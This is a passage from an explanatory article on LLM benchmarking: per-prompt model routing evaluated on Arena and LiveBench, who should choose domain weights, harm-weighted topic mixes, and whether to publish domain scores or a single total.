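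Frick and colleagues tested the predictions more directly in January 2025 by sending each Arena visitor's prompt to whichever of 34 models their system predicted would do best. The most successful version scored 1,389 points, compared with 1,364 for the best individual model. Under the Elo formula used in chess, that lead means it would win about 54% of votes that were not ties against that model. When each was judged by its weakest category, the lead over the best individual model was 51 points. A version of the system also beat every individual model in its pool on LiveBench, whose questions have right answers, so its advantage was not limited to matching voters' tastes.

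The 25-point gain is modest for a system that could choose a different model for every prompt, and it came from models that are now almost two years old. A new model has no rating in the system until it has votes and someone has retrained the predictor. This delay matters because the strongest models change every few months.

### Who should set the weights

Jung and colleagues object that a small group of benchmark makers decides what counts, while people with very different needs rely on the results. Their tool lets people choosing a model for a product, who know far more about its users than a benchmark maker does, decide instead.

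But Jung and colleagues acknowledge that these users may have narrow aims or misunderstand what they need. An organization's existing biases can also affect its weights. Someone who already prefers a model could keep adjusting the topics until it comes first, perhaps without realizing it. Choosing the weights before looking at the ranking would prevent this, though the tool's constant updating encourages users to look at the ranking first.

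A vendor has a stronger reason than a buyer to adjust the domain weights. If its model beats a competitor's in any domain, some set of weights will rank it ahead of that competitor overall. A vendor's poor weights mislead other people, whereas a buyer's mostly harm the buyer's own decision. It therefore seems reasonable to let buyers choose freely and to expect anyone who publishes a ranking to justify its weights.

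*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark makers publish separate scores for a few standard settings, each weighted by how people use models there. Readers could then choose the setting closest to their own without inventing weights. The paper also suggests reweighting Arena's prompts or users to match a target population, and weighting each HELM scenario by how common it is and how much is at stake.

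Weighting topics by the harm a wrong answer would do, as well as by how often they come up, can greatly change the mix. Suppose 95% of an assistant's questions are about recipes and 5% are about drug interactions. If a wrong answer about drugs does 20 times as much harm, the weights are proportional to 0.95 × 1 and 0.05 × 20, so drug interactions get just over half of the total. The figure of 20 is a judgment about harm that can't be derived from usage logs. The logs belong mostly to the companies whose models are being ranked, so outside test makers often have to rely on the usage data those companies publish.

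### Domain scores or one number

Benchmark publishers can avoid arguments about weights by reporting a score for each domain and no total. A hospital could then compare models on medicine, and a travel company could compare them on travel. Separate scores would also show where models with similar averages have different strengths.

But readers still have to choose, and most choices involve more than one domain. Without a published total, they weigh the domains in their heads, as the participant who discounted the decimal questions did, and nobody else can check the weights. Vendors could also advertise their most flattering domain scores.

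A long list of scores is also easy to misread. If two equally good models took a test with 57 subjects, about three subjects would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance. A buyer who looked only for large gaps could mistake these chance differences for real strengths.

A single number also makes it easy to follow progress over many years and models. Even *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, which argues that totals hide important differences, calls them "vital for high-level progress tracking". A set of weights works well for this purpose if it stays the same from year to year, even if it suits no particular user.

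A test maker can publish the domain scores and a total without rerunning any models. The total needs a stated target mix of topics, and recalculating it under two or three other plausible mixes shows how much the choice matters. If one model leads under all of them by more than the margin of error, a buyer can rely on the total. If the leader changes, the buyer has to decide which topics matter most before using the scores to choose a model.
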